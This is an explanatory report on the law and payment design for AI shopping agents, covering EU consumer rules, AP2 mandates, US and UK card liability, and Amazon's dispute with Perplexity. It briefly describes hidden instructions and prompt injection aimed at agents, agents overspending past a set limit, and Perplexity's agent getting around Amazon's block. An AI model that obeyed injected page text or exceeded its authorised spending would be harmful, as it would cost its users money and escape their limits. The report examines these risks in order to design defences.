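Some legal scholars argue that EU consumer law assumes a human buyer. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, many practices are illegal only if they would distort the decisions of the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that courts can consider cognitive biases when applying this test, but the average consumer is still assumed to be human.

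Hidden instructions or small changes to the pixels of a product photo could mislead an agent without affecting a person. An "average agent" would be hard to define because an agent's behaviour depends so much on its instructions and, as Ersoy and colleagues found, on the software around the model.

Scholars have also suggested that agents would be less vulnerable than people to pressure tactics. Cuvin and colleagues found that agents were more vulnerable than people to countdowns, but newer agents resisted similar messages much better. A rule based on the weaknesses of today's agents could therefore soon be out of date.

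Some consumer protections can also come too late when an agent makes the purchase. EU sellers must give customers certain information just before they buy, and must label the final button to make clear that pressing it means agreeing to pay. When an agent presses the button, the customer might not see the information or the label. The customer has already made the important decisions by choosing the agent and setting its spending limit. Scholars who stress this point want rules for how companies design shopping agents, as well as rules for shops.

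### Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission included such a rule in the Digital Fairness Act it proposed on 11 November 2026. The act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every EU country. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to discuss the proposal, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026).

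Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would apply to businesses that provide consumers with software that can make contracts for them, whether the software belongs to one shop or buys from many, according to the Irish law firm William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). When consumers first use the software, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria they set, or none. They could change this choice at any time. The law firm Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) gives a similar account and includes time limits and a maximum price among the possible criteria.

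If the coffee-machine buyer had required confirmation for anything over $100, the agent would have had to ask before placing the order and present key information about the contract, which should have revealed the subscription. This would have prevented the loss without anyone proving that the countdown was false. A buyer with confirmation turned off would have received no warning.

Even then, the buyer would keep their consumer rights. William Fry reports that this assurance is in the recitals, the introductory text that explains an EU law's purpose. Recitals help courts interpret the law but aren't binding on their own. The buyer would still have the right to withdraw because that right comes from a separate law.

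#### Agents with a conflict of interest

Article 26 has a stricter rule for agents whose providers earn money from sellers. If the shop pays the agent's provider a 10% commission, the provider earns $10 when the agent buys the cheaper machine and $18 when it buys the expensive one. According to William Fry, the agent would have to disclose the payment and get the buyer's confirmation, even if the buyer had turned confirmation off. The rule would also cover any other conflict of interest with the seller.

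An agent funded by user subscriptions could therefore buy without asking, whereas one funded by commissions would have to ask before every purchase that earned its provider money. This would give developers a reason to charge users instead of sellers, which would help because a developer funded by commissions gains little by making its agent harder to exploit. William Fry notes that the rule may also prevent a shop's own assistant from ever buying the shop's products without confirmation, because the shop has an interest in the sale.

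The rule depends on people reading what they approve. Someone who gets a confirmation request for every box of detergent may soon accept the requests without reading them. The disclosure would probably work better if the agent also showed the cheaper machine it rejected.

#### Fines and remaining gaps

The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package* explains that this power comes from a separate enforcement proposal and wouldn't apply to small and medium-sized businesses. The violation would also have to harm, or be likely to harm, consumers in at least two-thirds of EU countries that together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. National authorities would still handle smaller cases, such as a countdown in one national shop.

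Article 10 of the proposal would ban manipulative interfaces, and the accompanying list of dark patterns covers both tricks in the example. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* mentions fake countdowns, and Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) mentions pre-ticked boxes that add products or charges. But the ban concerns interfaces that manipulate consumers, and William Fry points out that Article 10 doesn't mention sellers who manipulate the agent itself, for example with hidden instructions. Whether the general rules would cover this depends on whether an agent's decision counts as the consumer's.

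Article 34 could also make hidden tricks easier to prove by letting courts and authorities order a business to disclose evidence of how an online practice works. A buyer who suspected that the shop had shown the agent a different page could use the provision to get evidence that only the shop has.

The proposal also leaves the validity of contracts to national law. If the agent misread "$100" as "$1,000", the buyer might have to pay in one EU country and not in another. A business could recover part of its loss from a partner that contributed to an unfair practice, including a software supplier, but only after the business itself has been held liable.

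None of this will help buyers soon. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, and that is unlikely before the end of 2028, according to Legal 500's *Inside The EU's Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

### Whether consumer law needs new rules

Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the European Commission that EU law already addresses the harms the Commission was worried about, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* (Goutbeek, 2025). Their submissions concerned the planned Digital Fairness Act as a whole, not shopping agents in particular.

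Both sides can cite the Commission's 2024 review. William Fry's *World Consumer Rights Day (Part 1)* (2026) reports that the review found existing laws suitable, but also found legal uncertainty, poor compliance and uneven enforcement. Legal 500 reports that the review concluded the laws weren't effective enough against current and emerging harms. These accounts are compatible, because a well-written law can fail if businesses ignore it. If poor compliance is the main problem, better enforcement might achieve more than another ban.

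In *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), the Brussels think tank CERRE sees no need to fundamentally revise the average-consumer test, but suggests that the new act could restate the court's recent rulings on it. CERRE also thinks that "fairness by design" should guide the interpretation of existing duties rather than become a separate duty. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, supports the proposal.

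The Commission estimates that manipulative practices cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year, according to TechCentral.ie. Cyprus Mail reports that the Commission expects the new rules to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year. These figures cover many kinds of practice, so they are a poor guide to how much shopping agents lose.

The defenders of existing law are mostly right about the coffee-machine example. EU law already prohibits the false countdown, lets the buyer reclaim payments added by the pre-ticked box and gives them 14 days to return the machine. Article 26 would also give the buyer a chance to stop the order before it was placed, which would help people who don't check their purchases within the 14 days.

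The case for a new rule is much stronger when only the agent can see the trick. The European Law Institute, an organisation of legal scholars and practitioners, has drafted such a rule. It would prohibit businesses from designing or operating a website in a way likely to seriously impair a digital assistant's ability to do its job. A court applying this rule wouldn't need to ask whether the average consumer would have noticed the trick, or whether software makes decisions.

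An honest shop can confuse an agent by accident. A new page layout might make a poorly built agent buy the wrong size, and the shop shouldn't have to pay for every such mistake. A narrower rule could cover false statements and hidden instructions aimed at agents, and exempt ordinary design changes. Shops would then know what to avoid, and developers would still have to build agents that can handle an unfamiliar page.

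Agents might also justify different rules on what sellers must disclose. People ignore long disclosures, but an agent can read hundreds of product details and pick out the ones that matter to its user. Some scholars therefore want sellers to give agents more information in machine-readable form. According to William Fry, Article 27 of the proposal instead eases information duties when both the buyer and the seller use automated systems. That would save sellers work, but buyers would depend more on their agents' ability to find the missing facts elsewhere.

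### How much of the loss each system would undo

The result depends heavily on when the buyer notices. The table assumes that they have barely used the machine, that the shop told them about any right to withdraw, and that returning it costs $12. After three months they have also paid $75 for coffee.

| | Noticed a week after delivery | Noticed after three months |
|---|---|---|
| US | No general right to return an online purchase; depends on the shop's policy or a legal claim | May recover the $75 if the subscription lacked valid consent; needs a separate claim over the machine |
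| UK | Gets back the $180 and can end the subscription; pays $12 for postage | Can probably reclaim the $75; needs to prove a claim over the machine |
| EU | Gets back the $180 and can end the subscription; pays $12 for postage | Can probably reclaim the $75; needs to prove a claim over the machine |

Within the first two weeks, British and European buyers can recover almost all of the loss and then buy the $100 machine. American buyers may do equally well if the shop accepts returns, as many do, but a shop that sets out to exploit agents has little reason to offer a generous returns policy.

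After three months, a buyer who wants to return the machine or recover the $80 will generally have to show that the countdown led to the purchase. EU law already allows victims of unfair practices to seek compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract, and Jones Day reports that the proposal keeps that right. An agent may provide better evidence than a human shopper because its log might record that it chose the $180 machine because the sale was about to end, although a model's stated reasoning doesn't always show what influenced its choice.

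Few people would go to court over $80. They are more likely to ask their bank or card company to reverse the payment, but rules on unauthorised payments may not help someone who gave the agent their card and told it to buy a coffee machine.

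## Card payments by agents: signed mandates, spending limits and who bears the loss

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the buyer authorised. If the bank looks into the coffee-machine purchase, it may have a record of the $180 paid to the shop but not of the $100 limit.

Payment companies are trying to make agent payments safer with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Software can check a mandate before any money moves, and the user can produce it later as evidence. Even with a mandate, who bears the loss from a bad purchase depends on payment law, the card network's rules and the kind of card the agent used.

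### Roles and mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open standard for these mandates. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides each purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds products and puts the order together, and the merchant sells the products. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor takes the money. The fifth role is the trusted surface, a screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate.

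One company can fill several roles. A language model normally runs the shopping agent and may run some of the other roles, but it can never run the trusted surface. Deterministic code has to do all the checking. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the checks work the same way whether the agent is malicious, deceived or careless.

AP2 uses two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and with which card. The agent shows it to the credential provider, which may share it with the card network. The payment processor also receives it. Because the two mandates are separate, a bank can check the amount without learning what the customer bought.

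Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, and a closed mandate authorises one particular order. A user who is present at checkout approves the closed mandates directly. A user who wants the agent to buy later signs open mandates in advance, and the agent then signs closed mandates that must meet their conditions.

Two cryptographic tools, digital signatures and hashes, make mandates hard to alter. Only the holder of a private key can make a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing even one character of the document changes the code.

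### Buying a coffee machine with a mandate

Suppose the buyer wants one coffee machine, from one particular shop, for at most $100, and wants the agent to give up after Friday. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how a purchase like this works when the user is away:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one coffee machine and an open payment mandate for at most $100 on the buyer's card. Both name the shop and expire on Friday night.
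2. The trusted surface shows the drafts to the buyer, who approves them with a fingerprint. The surface signs them with the buyer's key. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.
3. The buyer leaves. The agent finds a machine for $90 and goes to checkout, where the shop signs a record of the items and the price.
4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. It puts the hash of the shop's record in both and signs them with its own key.
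5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures, the expiry date and the $90 price against the limit, and then issues a payment token, which stands in for the card number.
6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the shop. The shop compares the hash with its own record, checks the buyer's conditions and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. It then issues a signed payment receipt, and the shop issues a signed checkout receipt.

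The second step can catch a misunderstanding before the agent starts shopping. If the buyer asked for a limit of $100 and the agent understood $1,000, the buyer sees the wrong figure on the screen and can refuse to sign. A merchant that can't tell whether an order meets the conditions can also send it back for the buyer to approve.

AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign instead of the user. The user then needs no key, but the mandate is weaker evidence in a dispute with the provider, because the provider itself vouches for what the user approved.

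### Overspending, changed baskets and reused mandates

If the agent chose the $180 machine, the credential provider would reject the payment mandate and wouldn't issue a token, so the buyer would lose nothing.

This protection depends on who checks the buyer's conditions. The shop has to check them too, but it has little reason to refuse its own sale, so the payment mandate in the example names the permitted shop as well as the price. If only the checkout mandate named the permitted shop, a dishonest shop that wasn't permitted would be responsible for refusing its own sale. AP2's documentation also allows a merchant to act as credential provider. A shop in both roles would be the only one checking its prices, unless the card network also checked the mandate.

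The hash protects the order from later changes. If the shop added a $25 coffee subscription after the agent had signed, the hash would change and the payment processor should reject the order. The hash doesn't help if the subscription was in the order from the start, as with a pre-ticked box. The condition "one coffee machine" would rule the subscription out, but the shop checks that condition, and the credential provider might see only today's total of $90. A token limited to this order shouldn't work for next month's $25 charge, although the buyer could still owe the money.

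The same link stops a replay, in which someone resubmits an old approval to collect a second payment. The old approval contains the old order's hash, which won't match a new order's. After Friday, the credential provider should also reject the open mandate. The specification recommends the shortest expiry date that gives the agent time to finish its task.

An agent could also try to use one open mandate for several orders. AP2 forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But this rule applies to the agent, which the specification elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. A credential provider could enforce the rule by keeping a list of the mandates it has already honoured. That would work less well if the agent could use a second provider that didn't share the list.

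### Bad purchases that satisfy every condition

AP2 lets developers add new kinds of condition, but each one needs an exact rule for checking it. Software can check whether a coffee machine costs less than $100, but not whether it makes good coffee or whether the buyer would have preferred a different one.

*The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This*, a newsletter from the technology vendor TinyFish, gives an example from the law firm Goodwin. An agent books a flight that meets every condition the passenger set, since it is on the right route, under budget and from an approved seller. But the ticket is useless because its one-hour connection is too short for the passenger to clear customs and check their bags in again.

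The user could add a condition requiring at least three hours between flights, but would have to think of the problem first. People can recognise a bad purchase much more easily than they can list every way a purchase could be bad. Many of the failures in the shopping experiments by Li and colleagues would probably also have passed a mandate check, because few users would have thought to forbid the products that the shops promoted.

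A price cap also prevents only part of the loss. If the agent pays $99 for a machine that another shop sells for $70, the buyer loses $29 and no check fails. A seller who knew the cap could set its price at or just below it. In AP2, the merchant signs its price before it sees the buyer's mandate, and the agent has to reveal only the conditions that the merchant needs to check. But if the checkout mandate contains the cap, the merchant can use it to price the next order. An agent that mentions its budget while negotiating reveals the figure before the merchant signs a price.

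### A cap per purchase and a cap in total

Small losses can add up if a limit applies to each purchase and not to total spending. Suppose a user allows an agent to spend up to $100 per purchase for 30 days. If the agent can complete an order every ten minutes, it can place 4,320 orders in that time and spend $432,000. The card's credit limit would stop it much earlier, but a $5,000 limit would still allow 50 orders of $100 each.

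The losses could also build up slowly. If the agent places 200 orders of $20 and each is $4 too expensive, it spends $4,000 and wastes $800, though no order comes close to the per-purchase cap. A total cap of $500 would stop it after 25 orders and $100 of waste. The most an agent can spend is the smaller of the total cap and the per-purchase cap multiplied by the number of purchases. A cap on the number of purchases therefore limits spending even without a total cap.

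A $100 cap per purchase wouldn't stop the $3 money pump either, since each swap costs only $1. Claudius's $80 limit in the newsroom had the same weakness, because twelve purchases at the limit would have used up $960 of its $1,000.

If the agent obeys AP2's rule against reusing mandates, a $100 open mandate normally pays for one order, so the cap per purchase also limits total spending under that mandate. But someone who delegates all their household shopping won't want to sign 200 mandates. They might sign them without reading, or move to a service that offers one standing permission.

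A total cap also has drawbacks. An agent that has spent its $500 can't buy the next box of detergent, even at a good price, until the user raises the cap. A cap that resets every month limits only that month's loss. At $500 a month, an agent that overpays by the same proportion can waste $1,200 a year. Frequent small losses are also tedious to recover, because the customer has to identify each bad order and explain what was wrong with it.

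### How shops and networks recognise an agent

Card companies' existing fraud checks can block honest agents. Many online payments go through 3-D Secure, a system that helps the customer's bank judge whether the real cardholder is paying. According to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, the system can use up to 150 pieces of data, including the device, its location and the customer's behaviour. An agent may connect from a data centre and do no typing, so the bank asks for extra proof, such as a code sent by text message. The agent can't supply it, so the payment fails.

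The networks also divide card payments into those the customer starts and those a merchant starts later with a stored card. An agent's purchase fits neither group, because the customer isn't there when it happens and the merchant may never have dealt with the customer before.

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Visa's *From bot to buyer* says the protocol helps merchants tell legitimate agents from malicious bots. The agent sends the merchant three signed pieces of information: one shows that the network has approved the agent, one links the agent to a customer, and one covers the payment details. FBT Gibbons goes further than Visa's description, saying that the protocol also rejects a payment that exceeds what the customer authorised.

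A separate Visa product, Intelligent Commerce, handles the customer's instructions. Visa tells developers they can use it to store, change or cancel an instruction, obtain payment credentials for a purchase and receive notice of the result. Mastercard's equivalent, Agent Pay, also gives agents special payment tokens. Another protocol, from Stripe and OpenAI, uses a token in place of the customer's card details, so the model never handles them. The token works only for one merchant and one basket total.

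Identifying agents protects shops from bots and cardholders from some kinds of theft, but it doesn't protect a customer whose legitimate agent makes a bad purchase. It could even help a dishonest shop show agents a different page, because the shop no longer has to guess which visitors are agents.

### Approving each purchase with a fingerprint

OpenAI chose a more cautious design for ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the user sees the merchant, items, total and selected card before each purchase, then approves it with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant gets the real card details. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent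 payments* reports that each approval creates a record of what the user authorised.

The coffee-machine buyer would have seen $180 on the screen and could have refused. They might also have noticed the subscription if the shop had listed it among the items. But the screen shows only what the agent chose, so it wouldn't reveal a better machine the agent had overlooked. Someone who approves several orders a day may also stop reading them, the same weakness that affects confirmation under the EU's proposed rules.

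The wallet is available only to a limited group of ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US. OpenAI plans to let users delegate purchases later by setting spending limits, product categories and time periods, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet* notes that the first version doesn't include these controls. Starting with individual approval may suit customers, as many shoppers are still reluctant to let agents have the final say, according to Sataua (2026) in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*.

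Buyers keep their existing card protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective goods. But a signed approval could make it harder for buyers to win a dispute by claiming that the agent acted alone, for example if they confirmed a $180 purchase with a fingerprint.

### Debit cards and Regulation E

Under US law, a customer's protection against unauthorised payments depends heavily on whether the agent pays by debit card or credit card. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits the customer's losses from unauthorised debit card payments and other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 after that, and a customer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement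 can lose more.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. A transfer by someone to whom the customer gave the card or login details is not unauthorised, unless the customer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission.

Under the official commentary on this rule, a customer who lends a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person spends more than the customer allowed. The coffee machine case looks much the same, because the buyer gave the agent a way to pay and the agent went over the limit. The buyer also has a coffee machine, so it would be hard to argue that they got no benefit.

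Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* describes the question of who bears the loss as largely settled in the banks' favour. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns, slightly more cautiously, that consumers may be liable for their agents' costly mistakes. FBT Gibbons sees a gap in the law because Regulation E's test is whether the customer authorised the agent, with no separate category for an authorised agent that does the wrong thing, such as buying the wrong replacement filter at double the price.

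Signed mandates could weaken the banks' case for making customers bear the loss. The usual justification is that a bank can't know what a customer has privately agreed with a relative. But a bank that had received a signed $100 limit could have refused the $180 payment, so a court might find that the customer never gave the agent access for a payment of that size. However, the text makes an exception only for a customer who has withdrawn the agent's permission, so a customer who relied on this argument could easily lose.

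The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief got the card from the customer by fraud or robbery, which should cover a fake shopping app that steals card details. The position is less clear when a genuine agent follows hidden instructions on a web page and pays a criminal, because the criminal never had the card details and the agent had permission to use them.

### Credit cards and Regulation Z

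Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct would lead a reasonable seller to believe the agent had permission.

A cardholder can be liable for purchases it had forbidden, as in the 1991 case *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems*. A company had let a pilot use its card to buy fuel, but not for charter flights. The pilot charged about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights anyway, and a federal appeals court held that the company had to pay. The fuel sellers couldn't tell a permitted purchase from a forbidden one.

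A shop that sees only a valid card is in the same position as those fuel sellers. A shop that also receives a signed mandate with a $100 limit can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend $180, so the cardholder would have a better argument than the company had in 1991.

Credit card holders can also dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, whether or not the agent had authority to buy them. According to Mondaq, this gives them more room to back out of an agent's purchase, and the merchant usually bears the loss, not the bank. A buyer who opens the box and keeps the machine has probably accepted it, though, and a later dispute over its quality isn't a billing error.

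For some purchases over $50, a cardholder can also refuse to pay the card company on the same grounds they could use against the seller. This applies only to the unpaid part of the bill, and the purchase must generally have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their home. State law determines where an online purchase takes place.

| What went wrong | Debit card, under Regulation E | Credit card, under Regulation Z |
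|---|---|---|
| A thief uses stolen card details | Loss limited if the customer reports it in time | Cardholder pays at most $50 |
| Agent spends $180 despite a $100 limit | Customer probably pays | Cardholder probably pays if the shop couldn't see the limit |
| Machine never arrives | Not covered; the customer depends on network rules or a claim against the shop | Cardholder can dispute the charge |
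| Machine works but is a poor choice | Customer pays | Cardholder pays |

The Consumer Bankers Association notes that card networks have also voluntarily promised cardholders zero liability for unauthorised transactions, and that they offer chargebacks, which let a customer's bank take a disputed payment back from the merchant. The zero-liability promise removes the $50 loss in the first row, and chargebacks can help debit card holders whose goods don't arrive. Neither protection settles whether a payment counts as unauthorised when an agent exceeded its instructions.

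Companies that use agents have less protection than consumers do. State law based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers wire transfers and commercial payment orders. If the bank and the company agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the company generally has to accept the payment even if nobody at the company authorised it. A firm whose purchasing agent can pass the security check therefore bears most of the risk.

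### Visa's responsibility rule

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for payments by agents to 18 April 2026. According to Mondaq, Visa requires companies that provide such agents to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records. When FBT Gibbons compared Visa's rules with Mastercard's, Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents.

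Visa's framework also makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to a rule quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*. The article quotes only part of the rule, and the rest may narrow it. Read literally, the quoted part would make the buyer responsible for the $180 purchase even if the provider's software had failed to apply the $100 limit.

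A network rule can't remove rights that federal law gives consumers. Visa states that its rules govern the financial institutions in its system, so a cardholder would normally be bound only through the terms of their card. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let a bank use those terms to take away a customer's rights, and the Truth in Lending Act sets the limit on liability for unauthorised use. But these protections are of little use if the agent had authority, which Visa's rule assumes.

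A rule that treats an agent's purchase as the buyer's own should still let the buyer dispute goods that never arrive, defective goods or a second charge for the same order, as a human shopper can. Someone whose card details were stolen can still say that no agent of theirs was involved. The buyer also keeps any right to cancel the contract with the shop, but probably can't argue that they never wanted the particular item the agent bought.

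TinyFish found no dispute code for agents in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides, and no field for the contents of a mandate. A customer with a signed $100 limit could therefore find no obvious place to enter it on the dispute form. Visa was developing dispute rules for agents, according to PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf*. Banks were also worried that customers would call to say an agent had misunderstood which product they wanted. These disputes may be harder to settle than ones over a click, which clearly records what the customer chose, because a conversation may support either account.

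### Consent to a payment in the UK

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in a form agreed with the bank. The bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to show that it was authorised, and a record of the card's use isn't necessarily enough.

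The coffee-machine buyer could argue that they consented to a series of payments of up to $100, which did not include one for $180. The bank could reply that consent depends on the agreed procedure, and that the payment passed every step of it. If the bank had agreed to check a mandate as part of that procedure, the $180 payment did not have the form of consent that both sides had accepted. The bank would have the better argument if the buyer had only typed their card number into the agent's settings. It might also claim that the buyer had broken the card's terms by sharing the details, which can make a customer liable for the whole loss if they acted with gross negligence.

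Another rule covers payments made through the seller, including card payments. A customer can ask for a refund within eight weeks if they didn't approve an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. This might help someone who told an agent to buy detergent and was charged $300. It would seldom help when the price is just under a spending cap, because someone who approves spending up to $100 can reasonably expect to pay $99.

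Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also makes British credit card companies jointly liable with the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract when an item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000. If the fake countdown counts as a misrepresentation, the buyer could claim from the card company without pursuing the shop. An agent that splits an order into items costing £100 or less could lose the buyer this protection without anyone noticing.

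Visa has tested agent payments in Europe with passkeys, which let a customer approve a payment with the fingerprint or face check on their device. Visa says each transaction is linked to a verified user and their explicit instruction. This link would help a bank prove consent if the agent followed that instruction, and would help the customer if it did not.

### Claims against the agent's provider

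Besides the bank, the shop and the customer, the company that supplied the agent could also be made to pay. It could have stopped the $180 purchase by enforcing the buyer's limit, and it is the only one of the four that can correct the agent. At a banking conference in November 2026, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports.

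Mondaq considers disputes between user and provider the real legal risk, because payment law doesn't resolve them. Following Visa's rules may protect a provider from network fines, but a user can still sue the provider for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority they gave it. A signed mandate would make such a claim much easier to prove, although the provider writes the contract.

American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*. That spares the cardholder a dispute with the provider. It also gives American Express a reason to refuse registration to agents that often make mistakes, or to charge their developers more. American Express still needs to define an erroneous purchase. Spending $180 against a $100 limit is clearly an error, but it is less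 clear whether the promise should cover an agent that pays $99 for a $70 machine, since the agent may have followed its instructions.

If American Express pays for every mistake, cardholders have less reason to set a sensible limit or check an order before approving it. American Express could reduce this moral hazard by covering only purchases that broke a recorded instruction. Cardholders would then have to set a limit to be protected, and would still pay for bad purchases within it.

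For most agent purchases, nobody has made a comparable promise. Worldpay, a payment processor, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that how merchants, card issuers and agent platforms divide losses is largely unresolved for disputes beyond straightforward fraud. The Consumer Bankers Association expects little new regulation soon and suggests that the industry write private rules covering developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks. It also warns that agents looking for lower fees may pay through newer systems outside the card networks, where customers might have no chargeback.

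## Marketplaces as gatekeepers: Amazon against Perplexity

A bank usually learns about a bad purchase after the shop has taken the money. An online marketplace can act earlier, because it controls which sellers a buyer's agent sees, how they describe their goods and when they get paid. It can also try to keep the agent out. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over whether Perplexity's agent may shop in Amazon's store for its users.

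### What a marketplace can do for a naive agent

A marketplace can check sellers before any agent deals with them. In the US, the INFORM Consumers Act has since 2023 required marketplaces to verify the identity, bank account and contact details of sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within a year. This makes it harder for a banned seller to return under another name.

Standard listings help an agent compare products. If every seller must fill in the same fields for price, size and delivery date, the agent relies less on the seller's own description, where false claims and hidden instructions usually appear. The marketplace can also hold the buyer's payment. Amazon generally keeps a seller's money until about a week after delivery, so a seller who never ships has little to gain.

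Amazon's A-to-z Guarantee refunds customers when an item from a third-party seller never arrives or differs from its listing, and the seller won't fix the problem. Customers don't have to sue or prove that the seller lied. Amazon also accepts returns of most items within 30 days, which gives American buyers something close to the European right to withdraw from a purchase. But this return policy is voluntary, and Amazon can change it.

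A marketplace also sees complaints from many buyers at once. Few people would pursue a seller over $4, but a marketplace that gets 500 similar complaints can remove the seller.

These measures would protect the buyer of the counterfeit headphones. They do much less for an agent that pays $99 for a coffee machine when another seller offers it for $70, because the machine arrives and works. The buyer could return it, but would first have to notice the lower price.

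### What a marketplace can do against one

Marketplaces also sell the top positions in their search results. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* puts Amazon's advertising revenue for 2025 at roughly $68.6 billion.

Suppose two sellers offer equally good coffee machines that cost them $50 each to supply. One charges $70 and the other $99, and the marketplace takes a 15% commission. Before advertising costs, the cheaper seller makes $9.50 on each sale and the expensive one makes $34.15. If agents buy whatever is at the top of the page, the expensive seller can win the top spot by bidding slightly more than $9.50 per sale. The marketplace then earns about $24.35 per machine, compared with $10.50 if it listed the cheaper machine first without charging for the spot, and the buyer pays $29 more.

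Agents that compare prices would ruin this strategy, because the top place would no longer guarantee a sale. A marketplace that sells advertising therefore has a reason to prefer customers who don't compare, and to keep out software that compares for them. Shopping tests by Li and colleagues suggest the strategy could work on some capable agents, since sponsored listings led even GPT-5.6 Sol to buy worse products when it used little reasoning.

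A marketplace can also withhold its data from outside agents. Amazon has records of what a customer has bought, what similar customers returned and how prices have changed. In remarks quoted by Customer Experience Dive, Amazon's chief executive said he expected to find ways to partner with outside agents, but complained that they lack personalisation and shopping history and often get prices and delivery estimates wrong. Amazon could fix much of this by sharing its data with agents its customers have authorised.

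### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop in a user's own Amazon account. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's page, and the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site.

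Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity dated 31 October 2025, gives Amazon's account of the dispute. In November 2024, Perplexity's earlier "Buy with Pro" feature was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store unless the companies reached a deal. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet shopping in the store while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

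The letter demanded that Comet identify itself and respect Amazon's decisions about agents. Kaba also argued that Comet put customers' data at risk, citing reports that it was vulnerable to phishing and prompt injection. Kaba said Comet might not choose the best price or delivery option, and complained that it didn't offer to add products to a customer's existing deliveries, which can reduce the number of shipments.

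Perplexity replied in a blog post called "Bullying is not innovation", accusing Amazon of "blocking user choice" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025) and arguing that people should be able to choose their own assistants. It also said Amazon's position was about advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the ads (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*). In its appeal, Perplexity added that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

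Perplexity is probably right that Amazon has a financial reason to block agents, but wrong to suggest that agents are immune to advertising. Amazon's security concerns are reasonable even if it has other motives, because a hijacked agent in a logged-in account could spend the customer's money or reveal their address.

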